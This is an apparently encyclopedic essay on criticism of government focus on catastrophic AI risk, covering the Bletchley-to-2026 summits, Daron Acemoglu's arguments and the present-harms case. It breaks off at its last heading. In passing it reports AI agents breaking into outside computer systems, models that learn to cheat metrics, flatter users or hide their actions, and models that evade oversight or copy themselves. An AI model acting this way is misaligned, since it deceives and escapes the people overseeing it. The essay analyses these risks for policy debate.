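# Critiques of the government focus on catastrophic AI risk, and the case for treating AI safety as ordinary product safety

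## How catastrophic risk became a government concern

Since 2023, governments have held summits, founded institutes and made agreements with companies in response to the possibility that artificial intelligence could one day cause a disaster. A number of economists, computer scientists and campaigners think this effort is misdirected because it draws attention away from harm that AI already does. Many of them add that governments should make AI safe in the way they make cars, medicines and kitchen appliances safe, through standards, tests, recalls and lawsuits. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made this case in an August 2024 column. Many researchers who study AI disasters reply that product rules rest on assumptions that do not hold for the most capable systems, though some of them nonetheless want product rules for these systems.

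### The terms of the dispute

"AI safety" has a broad sense and a narrow one, and people on both sides of the debate switch between them. In the broad sense, it means work to keep AI systems from causing harm of any kind, so an engineer who stops a talking toy from telling a child where to find matches is working on AI safety. The narrow sense, which is the disputed one, means work on catastrophic risks from very capable systems, such as testing whether a chatbot could guide an amateur through making a nerve agent.

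Catastrophic risk is the risk of mass death or of lasting damage to society as a whole, with human extinction as the extreme case. One example is a pandemic caused by a germ that a small group designed with a model's help. Present harms, also called near-term harms, are those that AI systems already cause. For example, a pensioner sends money to a fraudster because a cloned voice on the phone sounded like her grandson, or a screening program rejects a job applicant because of his race.

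A disaster could come from people who misuse an AI system, or from the system itself. Alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue the aims its designers or users intend, addresses the second possibility. Suppose a shop tells its customer-service program to raise satisfaction scores, and the program starts to refund everyone who complains. The scores go up as the shop asked, but the shop loses money. The manager can switch that program off. In a loss of control, a system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot readily stop it. The worry grows with AI agents, which take actions through software tools with little human supervision. For example, when a traveller asks for a weekend in Lisbon, an agent compares flights, fills in the forms and pays.

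A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The newest paid versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on frontier models, and newer models will replace these in a year or so. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a system that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. A program that could keep a small firm's books, draft its contracts and design its next product as well as the staff do would be close to AGI. Some writers use the term only for systems far more capable than any human, which causes a lot of confusion.

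A product safety regime consists of the standards, tests, recalls and liability rules that govern a class of goods. For example, the maker of an electric kettle builds it to a standard for insulation and automatic shut-off, and a laboratory tests it. If a batch overheats, the maker recalls it, and a customer who was burned can sue.

Some of these rules apply before a product is sold, and others apply after it causes harm. The strictest kind of rule before sale is approval regulation, under which a firm must test its product and a regulator may refuse its release based on the results. Such a rule can protect even the first person who would have been hurt, but it delays good products along with bad ones, and it works only if someone knows what to test for. Product liability requires a maker to compensate people injured by its defective product. It allows the product to be released at once and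 relies on the prospect of paying compensation to make the maker careful. It works only if the victim is able to sue, a court can trace the cause, and the maker has enough money to pay. These conditions usually hold for a kettle fire, but might all fail for a pandemic.

### Bletchley and Seoul

Before 2023, concern that AI might cause a catastrophe was mostly limited to academics, a few non-profits and some AI companies. In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern neural networks, and the heads of the AI developers OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

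Six months later the British government gathered ministers and company heads at Bletchley Park. The UK government (2023) announced that 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union had reached an agreement there. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) states that frontier models have the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". The signatories said this harm could come from intentional misuse or problems of control, and they were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

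The same signatories also called fairness, bias, privacy and data protection critically important, so Bletchley did not ignore present harms. But the governments treated the two kinds of concern differently. They welcomed work on bias and privacy that was already under way in existing forums. For frontier AI, they drew up their own agenda to identify shared risks, build evidence about them, develop national policies in proportion to the risk, and support an international research network. The declaration created no legal duties.

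A smaller group went further on the summit's second day. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records a statement by ten countries, the European Union and ten AI companies or company divisions that states and developers need to work together on testing. China had signed the declaration but was not in this group. Britain meanwhile launched the AI Safety Institute, a public body to test models and research safety. Ministers called it the world's first in a statement on the UK Parliament website, and they commissioned a report from Bengio on the state of the science. The United States set up its own institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and standards.

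Governments made their most specific promises on catastrophic AI risk at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources reproduces the texts in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Leaders of ten countries and the European Union agreed to support the new safety institutes and link them in an international network. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union agreed to work out thresholds at which the risk from a frontier model would be severe unless mitigated. Their two examples were a model that gives real help to terrorists or other non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons, and one that evades human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. China took part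 in the discussions, as the UK government noted in *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, but is not listed as a signatory.

Sixteen companies made a parallel pledge in Seoul. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), each would publish a framework that set out how it measured severe risks and at what point it would find them intolerable. If a company could not keep the risk below its threshold, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". This resembles approval regulation, except that the company itself sets the standard, with advice from governments "as appropriate", runs the test and decides whether to refuse. People who welcomed the pledge already disagreed about priorities. Bengio said that other regulatory measures would have to accompany it. Aidan Gomez, who runs the developer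 Cohere, praised it because he was glad that, since Bletchley, governments and industry had paid more attention to misinformation, data security and bias.

### Paris and the renaming of the institutes

France called its February 2025 meeting an "Action" summit and broadened the subject. The participants issued a statement on "Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet", stressing a diverse AI industry, human rights, and help for developing countries, but set no thresholds for severe risk. Business Standard (2025) reported that 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union backed the statement, while the United States and Britain refused to sign. The British government complained of a lack of "practical clarity", according to Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'*.

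Within days Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) said the new name fitted the institute's work on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* also announced a team on criminal misuse. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", according to an official statement quoted in GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* (2025).

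The record gives little support to the common view that the change was a retreat from catastrophic risk. Weapons of mass destruction stayed at the top of Kyle's list, and on 24 February a minister told Parliament that danger might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them (reproduced in Parallel Parliament, 2025). The institute gave up its work on bias, a present harm, but added staff to work on fraud and child abuse, which are also present harms. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, made a different complaint in its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025). It pointed to the AI Security Institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and warned that frontier models, which are vulnerable to cyber-attack, could themselves endanger national security if armed forces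 adopted them. By June 2026 the AI Security Institute was part of the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government, and its mission was to give governments a scientific understanding of "the risks posed by advanced AI".

The American change, on 3 June 2025, had a sharper tone. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. According to the department, CAISI would make voluntary agreements with developers and test their models for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also examine foreign systems for hidden back doors and resist burdensome regulation of American technology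 abroad.

Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and global competition. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, reported the opposite view, that the institute's core mission continued under a new name. Both views are partly right. The institute kept testing whether models could help with weapons and hacking. But the word "demonstrable" limits its work to dangers that someone can already show, and the department's list of tasks omits a risk that ministers had included in the Seoul text a year earlier, that a developer might lose control of its own model.

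### New Delhi and Washington

The summit in New Delhi in February 2026 drew far more governments than Bletchley had, but it left out catastrophic risk. The final list of endorsers from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has ninety countries, including the United States, Britain and China, along with the European Union and a United Nations fund for agriculture. The declaration covers affordable access to AI, skills, scientific research, energy use and economic growth, and does not contain the words "safety" or "risk". On security, the signatories recognise the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures". Otherwise they mostly "take note" of non-binding charters and guidelines. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described a week of heavy investment but fewer binding commitments.

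The subject returned in Washington within months. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic presented Claude Mythos Preview, a frontier model that was markedly good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) describes the order as asking developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess these models before release. The framework is voluntary, according to Greenberg Traurig's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026).

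On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of commitments on internal controls and audits for frontier models. An order issued the same day made "super intelligence" the administration's official name for AI in general, whatever a system's abilities. The accord is also voluntary, but *What's In A Name?* (2026), by lawyers at Arnold & Porter, observes that such commitments can over time shape what people expect of a reasonable company, even one that did not sign. That could matter because a judge may have to decide whether a developer took enough care.

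Trump then formed a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reported in November that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the force and that its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. On 3 December members of the force met the six signatories, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, and agreed on deadlines. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company agreed that by the end of 2026 it would form an internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will monitor the alignment of its models, so that they do not enter computer systems "in unexpected ways". Minimum standards for these controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have a committee of independent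 directors review compliance by then. Loss of control, which was absent from the Commerce Department's list in 2025, is thus back on the American agenda.

The European Union's AI Act places legal duties on developers, but the other governments in this history have mostly relied on declarations, public testing bodies and promises from companies. Critics and defenders of that record disagree about whether the focus on catastrophe is misdirected when AI systems already cause injuries and fraud. They also disagree about whether ordinary product safety, with rules before sale and liability after harm, would be enough even for the most capable systems.

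## Acemoglu's argument that the AI safety debate has the wrong target

On 5 August 2024, Project Syndicate published "The AI Safety Debate Is All Wrong" by Daron Acemoglu, who studies how institutions and technology affect prosperity and who shared the Nobel prize in economics two months later. In the column, which the Oman Observer reprinted as *The AI safety debate is all wrong* (2024), he argues that people worry about how a future superintelligence will behave when they should worry about who will control AI in the years before one exists. He discusses product safety in only one sentence near the start, and in most of what follows he argues that safe design would not be enough.

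### Cars, drugs and lawnmowers

Acemoglu thinks makers should design every technology as safely as possible, whether it is a car, a drug, a machine tool or a lawnmower, and he regrets that social media did not get more scrutiny in its early days. But he thinks the AI debate focuses far too much on catastrophic risks from AGI, a term he uses only for a superintelligence.

"As safely as possible" is stricter than any real product rule. No regulator limits cars to a top speed of 15 miles an hour, although that would make them safer, because regulators accept some risk in return for a product's benefits. How they do this varies by product. A new drug, for example, needs permission before sale, while a new lawnmower does not. Acemoglu lists both without saying which of them AI resembles, although a developer would face very different rules in the two cases.

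The principle also applies equally to present and catastrophic harms. If a model could help someone make a nerve agent, designing it as safely as possible includes dealing with that danger, just as a lawnmower maker has to deal with the blade. A researcher who works on catastrophic risk can therefore fully accept Acemoglu's starting point.

### The driver in Charlottesville

Acemoglu argues that people can use any technology for good or bad, so what matters is who controls it, what they want and which regulations bind them. He writes that no amount of safety research would have prevented the August 2017 attack in Charlottesville, Virginia, in which a man drove his car into people protesting against a white supremacist rally and killed a woman.

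He thinks the AI debate misses this because it treats the machine as a person. Anyone who believes AI systems have personalities may conclude that the only option is to give them the right values. One of his examples is Anthropic, which trains its models on a "constitution", a written set of ethical principles. Another is Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem*, which Acemoglu describes as mostly about AGI. That is an odd description, since the book opens with chapters on bias, fairness and transparency in systems that were already in use.

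The Charlottesville example shows the limit of comparing AI to a consumer product. A driver can deliberately kill people with a car that has passed every crash test. Societies deal with such drivers through licences, policing, criminal law and concrete bollards, none of which the carmaker supplies. Good design is still necessary, but a government that applied only design standards and recalls to AI would leave out the equivalent measures against people who misuse it.

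However, the car example applies less well to chatbots. A car cannot detect whether its driver plans to commit a murder, but a chatbot gets its instructions in words, and its developer can train it to refuse some of them. Design can therefore reduce misuse by customers, although some find ways around the refusals. It does much less to prevent misuse by the developer, who can remove the refusals.

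The complaint about personality is also weaker than it looks, because the worry about alignment does not depend on models being scheming people, though some writing about AI does make them sound that way. The customer-service program that gave everyone refunds went wrong without having a personality. Acemoglu made a similar observation in an October 2026 post, writing that plants and insects have goal-driven, largely autonomous behaviour without being what people usually call intelligent. By the same reasoning, an AI system can pursue the wrong goal without having a mind. Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, reproduces the post in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (2026).

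### Corporation X

Acemoglu anticipates the objection that an AGI's values would matter a great deal because no guardrail could contain something so intelligent. He thinks AGI is highly unlikely on AI's current path, but he responds with a thought experiment that assumes it will arrive.

Acemoglu defines T as the date on which someone invents AGI, say 2040, or the date on which AI systems start to act for themselves, if that comes first. He then considers the world one year before T. AI systems are on the verge of superintelligence, so they are already highly capable, but humans are still in charge of them. Acemoglu calls these humans Corporation X, though they could also be a government or a group of firms.

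Acemoglu writes that Corporation X can use its system to destroy democracy and enslave people if it wants to. Guardrails against malicious use make no difference, since the company can use its own technology however it likes. Even without bad intentions, it might enrich its shareholders until inequality is too high for democracy to work. A rival, Corporation Y, would not help much, because competition could make both companies more ruthless. Acemoglu concludes that the threat people expect from AGI would arrive before AGI, and that we would not be safe even if researchers solved alignment.

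Acemoglu defines T as the day AGI arrives or the day AI systems start to act for themselves, whichever comes first. By that definition, no system can escape its operators before T, because the day it began to act for itself would be T. So the thought experiment offers no evidence that people will stay in control until AGI is close.

The same definition undermines his claim about how powerful the systems are. Suppose that AI agents begin to act for themselves in 2026 and that AGI arrives in 2040. T is then 2026. In 2025 no company had a system it could use to enslave a country, so Corporation X was not yet the threat that the argument requires. If Acemoglu instead fixed T at 2040, self-acting systems would exist for fourteen years before AGI, and it would no longer be obvious that humans were in control in 2039.

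Much of the argument holds despite this. A few people may well gain enormous power from an AI system before any system escapes control, and an obedient system is more useful to them than an unreliable one. If alignment means that the system does what its owner wants, better alignment makes a malicious owner more dangerous, and technical work on obedience does not address this problem.

Still, Acemoglu's argument shows only that alignment is insufficient, which is a reason to add accountability but not to give up alignment. Even if Corporation X handed its system to a public agency with honest staff, overseen by independent courts and a free press, the agency would need the system to do what it asked.

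Corporation X is also a catastrophic risk, since a company that ended democracy would do lasting damage to society as a whole. In another Project Syndicate column, which MIT News quotes, Acemoglu calls AI "one of the gravest threats that humanity has ever faced", though not mainly because machines might rule over us. He and the safety researchers agree that AI could do enormous damage but disagree about where the damage would come from, so a government that followed his advice would still be trying to prevent a catastrophe.

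Some of Acemoglu's academic work describes how a society could reach such a point without AGI. *Yapay zeka demokrasiyi yok edecek*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü, summarises "Automation and Repression", a paper he published in June 2026 with A. Arda Gitmez and Mehdi Shadmehr. Their mathematical model starts from a stable democracy. As machines take over tasks, workers receive a smaller share of income and the owners of capital accumulate wealth, which they must either share or use to pay for repression. The further automation goes, the more likely they are to choose repression. This makes the slow version of the Corporation X story coherent, but we cannot learn from a model how likely the story is.

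Another of his models also poses a problem for the product-safety approach. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) consider AI agents that give each person accurate, personal advice. If people readily cut back their own effort to learn, and the advice is accurate enough, the general knowledge that this effort used to produce can vanish. Society is then better off with advice that is less accurate than it could be. Everyone ends up worse off even though each customer's product works and would pass inspection.

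Whether a Corporation X will exist depends on how concentrated the industry becomes. Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, pressed Acemoglu on this in July 2026 in Conversations with Tyler's *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite*. Many large American companies already use open-source models, often Chinese ones, which by some accounts are only nine months behind the best proprietary systems. Cowen asked why anyone should fear centralised power in such a competitive market.

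Acemoglu said he goes back and forth on whether power will concentrate in the companies that build the large models. He put the chance that competition will prevent this at about 30%, and added that he was making the number up. In that case, the developers would never gain the position he gave Corporation X in 2024. He still thought that large language models have a centralising element, because developers gather all the data they can into one model, and he inferred from the sums invested in these companies that investors expect a winner to take most of the market. A world of cheap, open models would have a different problem, since terrorists could use them too.

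### Stronger institutions, but which ones?

Acemoglu calls for much stronger institutions to rein in technology companies, and for democratic and civic action to hold governments accountable for the AI they control. He describes this task as separate from both alignment and correcting bias in AI models, and he thinks even a perfectly fair model could still serve a Corporation X. This sets him apart from critics who would simply shift attention from extinction to discrimination.

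The column names no law, agency or test. Jacobin's *For The Economist, Mentioning Workers’ Interests Is Heresy* (2026) defends Acemoglu against an attack in *The Economist*, but its introduction calls his similar proposals for steering technology towards shared prosperity "all too vague".

According to Yeni Akit's *Daron Acemoğlu, Nature'a yazdı*, a Turkish report on his article in the journal *Nature*, Acemoglu has since called for governments to tax income from labour and capital more evenly. He calculates that the American tax system gives firms a cost advantage of 20 to 25% for automating a job, even where a worker and a machine could do it at about the same cost. He also proposes independent public AI bodies in the United States, Britain and the European Union, modelled on the US National Institutes of Health, which fund medical research. These bodies would regulate AI and fund useful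 projects that companies neglect, such as tools that make workers better at their jobs. He does not want a regulator to decide which AI systems are good for workers, and told Cowen that he had never argued for one.

These measures would help most in the slow version of Acemoglu's story, in which inequality gradually weakens democracy. They would do little against a company that already had the means to seize power. To stop such a company, a government would need to know what the company's most capable system could do and have the legal power to intervene. The safety institutes that governments founded after Bletchley were a first attempt to find out what such systems can do, although they have mostly relied on the companies' consent. Someone who fears Corporation X therefore has a reason to give these institutes more power, even though they grew out of the debate that Acemoglu criticises.

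Acemoglu closes the column by attributing some of the interest in superintelligence to hype, which he says helps the industry attract talent and investors and gives its executives "another free pass". Companies can profit from making their products sound powerful, but this does not explain warnings from people who have nothing to sell, or from people who leave those companies. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and called the race between AI companies irresponsible, as Infobae's *Inteligencia distorsionada* (2026) reported. A motive to exaggerate is a reason to check a claim against other evidence, but it does not make the claim false.

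### Scott Alexander's reply

Acemoglu had made a cruder version of the argument in the *Washington Post* in 2021. He wrote that we should be afraid of what AI is now and not of what it might become, listed harms such as lost jobs and state surveillance, and told readers to "stop worrying about evil super-intelligence". Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes about AI risk, answered on his blog Astral Codex Ten, in *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?*

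Alexander's main objection was that a present danger is no evidence against a future one. Climate change already contributes to hurricanes and wildfires, but nobody concludes that it therefore cannot cause famine in 2100. He found no other argument against superintelligence in the article. He also thought the two concerns support each other, because a method that reveals how a parole algorithm reaches its decisions might later reveal whether an AGI is hiding its real goals.

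Alexander questioned the present harms too. Acemoglu had called the effect on employment the most ominous one. But he and his co-authors had found only that workplaces exposed to AI were hiring fewer people for non-AI jobs. They found no discernible effect on employment or wages across whole occupations and industries. This made it awkward to set aside a speculative future danger in favour of a present one that was hard to detect.

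Alexander's objection is logically correct. The best answer is that Acemoglu was giving advice about priorities, which did not require him to predict anything. Parliamentary committees can hold only so many hearings, and agencies have limited staff. If they use these on superintelligence, they have less left for surveillance, even if both dangers are real. A reader of Astral Codex Ten offered an example from Britain, where the focus on Covid meant that some people did not have a lump examined until their cancer was too advanced.

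This answer supports a weaker claim than the one Acemoglu made. "Spend less time on superintelligence" is sensible advice if attention is scarce and does more good when given to present problems, but "stop worrying" is sensible only if the future danger is also negligible. The answer also assumes that concern about catastrophe has displaced other work in AI policy, which an analogy with Covid cannot establish. Such concern displaces less work when the same research addresses both present and future problems, as in Alexander's parole example.

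Alexander's objection is weaker against the 2024 column, because Corporation X is itself a future danger. But another point he made in 2021 bears directly on the Charlottesville example, in which a person controlled the car. He wrote that criminals and dictators have always misused technology, and that electricity made them more efficient just as AI does. Superintelligent AI would be different, he argued, because it would be a new class of actor whose ethics people only partly control.

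### Acemoglu's views in 2026

By 2026 Acemoglu thought more highly of the technology. In *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis*, Lichtenberg (2026) quotes him as saying that you need "your head in the sand" to call AI a stochastic parrot, a dismissive term for a program that strings plausible words together without understanding them. Acemoglu praised progress in coding and mathematical proofs, but he was just as impatient with people who assume everything will work out fine.

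Acemoglu still expects automation to be slow. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, reports his estimates that AI will raise total factor productivity (how efficiently an economy uses its labour and capital) by about 0.55% over a decade, and that firms can profitably automate only about 5% of tasks in the near term. A month later he admitted to Cowen that models had advanced faster than he expected when he made those estimates. But he said useful applications had developed slowly, so he would revise his figures upwards "a little bit, but not radically".

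At a conference in Toronto in April, Acemoglu called the slow automation he forecasts good news for anyone who wants to regulate, because it leaves time to build a democratic framework for controlling very powerful companies (Hemmadi, 2026, *Any 'huge productivity boom' from AI will take longer than tech expects*). If developers did achieve AGI, he said, it would be "Goodbye to democracy, goodbye to shared prosperity, goodbye to jobs". So if automation moves faster than he expects, he has the same reason to act quickly as the people he criticises.

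Some people in the industry think Acemoglu is wrong. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Meta's chief AI officer announced late in 2026 that superintelligence "is arriving" and warned that humanity could lose control of it. Acemoglu reasonably advises a little scepticism whenever the head of an AI company calls the technology extraordinary, but this does not help to decide which forecast is right.

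Acemoglu's first concern remains control of the technology. elDiarioAR's *Daron Acemoglu, Nobel de Economía* describes a September event in Oxford where he said that the debate about extinction hides more immediate risks, and that "loss of control" is a better way to think about regulation than safety in the abstract. Unlike safety researchers, he used the phrase to mean that voters and their representatives are losing control because a handful of companies develop AI to automate work and centralise power. But he does not reject international safety rules, and he told Lichtenberg that the United States and China should share them.

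Acemoglu wrote the column *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (2026) after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into outside computer systems. Developers train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and they measure those results with crude numbers such as user approval, completed tasks and test scores. He argues that a model trained this way may learn to cheat on the measure, flatter the user or hide what it did. In a post on X, he compared the result to a car with an impressive engine but no working steering or brakes. He rejected the picture of a super-car with a mind of its own that wants to take over from the driver.

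Acemoglu's 2026 column makes a much more direct case for product safety than his 2024 column because it compares AI to a defective car. The earlier column used the example of Charlottesville, where the car worked and the driver was the danger. The version of the 2026 column published in Social Europe, *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter*, argues that nobody should rely on frontier models until they are roadworthy. It recommends simpler measures that are harder to cheat, and models that stay within a defined field such as legal work.

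It also brings him close to the researchers he had criticised. Gans points out that AI safety has traditionally been concerned with systems that pursue badly specified goals by unauthorised means, and that such a system can be both superintelligent and distorted. Acemoglu still disagrees in that he sees no compelling evidence that models will escape human control "if they are better trained and monitored". Many safety researchers could agree with that, but they worry that nobody yet knows how to train and monitor much more capable systems well enough, or that companies in a race will not take the time.

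Gans objects to the remedy for a different reason. He argues that if developers must keep AI inside safe, narrow fields, the public will discover fewer uses for it and only a few organisations will run experiments. He would rather deal with problems as they appear, much as societies deal with people's faults. If he is right, narrow models would work against one of Acemoglu's own aims, since Acemoglu recommends them partly because he thinks they would spread power more widely.

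## The case for putting present harms first

Acemoglu wants governments to worry about who controls AI. Other critics, mostly computer scientists, human rights organisations and trade unions, want them to start with the people AI systems already hurt. They make four arguments, and some people accept one while rejecting another. The first is that present harms are certain and fall on identifiable people. The second is that governments have too little attention, money and legislative time to spend much of it on speculation. The third is that talk of doom flatters AI companies and helps them shape the rules. The fourth is that fixing today's problems would build the institutions needed to deal with later risks.

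### From the pause letter to Bletchley and after

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit focused on extreme technological risks, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, according to Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*. The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a well-known critique of large language models, but the people who wrote that critique objected to the letter. One of them, Margaret Mitchell, who had overseen ethical AI research at Google, called ignoring active harms "a privilege that some of us don't have" in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

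They replied in a statement for DAIR (2023), the research institute of Mitchell's co-author Timnit Gebru. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks that help people recognise synthetic images, but thought that hype about "powerful digital minds" overshadowed them. They said the letter had left out three harms: companies' exploitation of workers and taking of other people's data, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few people's hands. They asked for laws that would make developers disclose their training data and model designs and answer for what their products generate. They also wanted the companies that build and deploy these systems to be responsible for making them safe to use, as a kettle manufacturer is under product safety law.

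That June the journal *Nature* published an editorial urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editors said that talk of doom, like a magician's sleight of hand, draws attention away from the real issues. The philosopher Huw Price quotes the editorial to criticise it (Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*).

Two days before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners wrote to Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) lists among the signatories the main British and American trade union federations, Amnesty International, Mozilla and the AI Now Institute. The signatories objected that Sunak had invited few of the people most affected by AI, and that the agenda dwelt on remote dangers from systems "built by the very same corporations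 who now seek to shape the rules". Sunak thought the focus was right. According to Computer Weekly, he said nobody needed to lose sleep over existential risk yet, but the consequences would be "incredibly serious" if it materialised.

Two later articles make a milder case than Acemoglu, who in 2021 told people to stop worrying about the future. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) accepts that a badly aligned superintelligence would be dangerous but recommends that policymakers and researchers spend most of their time on more urgent problems. In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, Kasirzadeh (2025), who has worked on existential risk herself, considers it a legitimate research topic but objects to treating extinction by a superintelligence as the only or most urgent reason for AI policy.

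### Harms with identifiable victims

The signatories of the Bletchley letter wrote about people who lose their jobs because of an algorithm or are unfairly profiled by lenders based on their postcode. They also mentioned biometric surveillance and discredited methods of predictive policing. There is now a good deal of evidence about such harms, though its quality varies.

Sexual deepfakes are the clearest example of present harm. In January 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok, the chatbot built by Elon Musk's company xAI, had produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Fraudsters also use deepfakes to imitate people's faces and voices. In 2024 a Hong Kong employee of the engineering firm Arup sent criminals about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes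 of the firm's finance chief and other colleagues.

In 2024, Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan of the University of Washington tested three language models for bias by attaching different names to real CVs and using the models to match them to jobs. The models favoured names associated with white people in 85% of the tests, and names associated with women in only 11%. Employers using such a model, and their applicants, might never notice the bias.

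Harm to young chatbot users is harder to count. In a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that advises families, 72% of teenagers had used an AI companion, a chatbot that acts as a friend or a character. About a third had discussed something serious with one instead of with a person. These teenagers were not necessarily harmed, but several families have sued chatbot companies over a child's death. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that in a given week, 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Many would have been in distress anyway, but a product that so many people use in a crisis can do a lot of damage if it responds badly.

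The critics are right that these harms exist, but some are more certain than others. Grok did make the images, but we do not know how many applicants have missed out on a job because of a biased model, or how many teenagers would be better off without an AI companion.

An unlikely danger can deserve more effort than a certain one if it is much worse. Suppose one kind of fraud ruins 10,000 people every year, and an AI system has a one in 10,000 chance each year of killing a billion people. The AI system would kill 100,000 people a year on average, even though in almost every year it would kill no one. Price sums this up as "big bang, low bar", meaning that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it must be before we can safely ignore it.

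Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather could make its seals fail. NASA's managers said they aimed for no more than one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the true risk at about one in 100. Price estimates that commercial aviation has about one serious accident in ten million flights. He thinks a technology that could kill everyone should be at least that safe.

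One objection is that nobody can calculate the probability of an AI catastrophe, and that a large enough imagined disaster could justify almost any precaution. Price replies that risk managers often have to work with rough expert judgements, and that the experts' numbers here are not tiny. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, cite a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as extinction. Such estimates are little more than informed guesses, but they would have to be too high by a factor of thousands before the risk became small enough to ignore.

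Price's principle is a good answer to *Nature*'s editors, who dismissed the worry as fearmongering. It works less well against Brookings, because a government can use it to decide when to take a risk seriously but not how much to spend on it. The right amount also depends on what the money would achieve. If a ministry knows how to stop fraud but has no idea how to prevent a loss of control, it could reasonably spend more on fraud even if loss of control is the greater danger.

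Critics also make a moral argument that does not depend on probabilities. Bristow and colleagues describe two stereotyped camps: one tries to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, and the other gives priority to those who already carry the heaviest burdens. Someone in the second camp may think that a woman whose classmates circulate a fake nude picture of her has a claim on the government now, however many future people other policies might protect. But this would not justify ignoring catastrophes, since a pandemic would also hit poor people hardest.

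Urgency is separate from certainty. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), published on the website of the research group fast.ai, responds to the one-sentence extinction statement of May 2023 by arguing that a global priority must be urgent as well as important, as the pandemic and the war in Ukraine were. It says that if the company heads who signed the statement really thought their next models might kill everyone, they should have shut down their data centres at once. That is a fair challenge to the company heads, but it doesn't address people who think the danger is ten years away and preparation will take ten years.

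The Brookings argument depends on there being plenty of time. In July 2025, Brookings argued that progress had slowed and that there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even at the level of an ordinary technician. By the autumn of 2026, leading developers were reporting that their models did a substantial share of their research work under human supervision. The companies measured this themselves, and it does not mean that superintelligence is near, but it weakens the case for waiting.

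### Does talk of doom help the companies?

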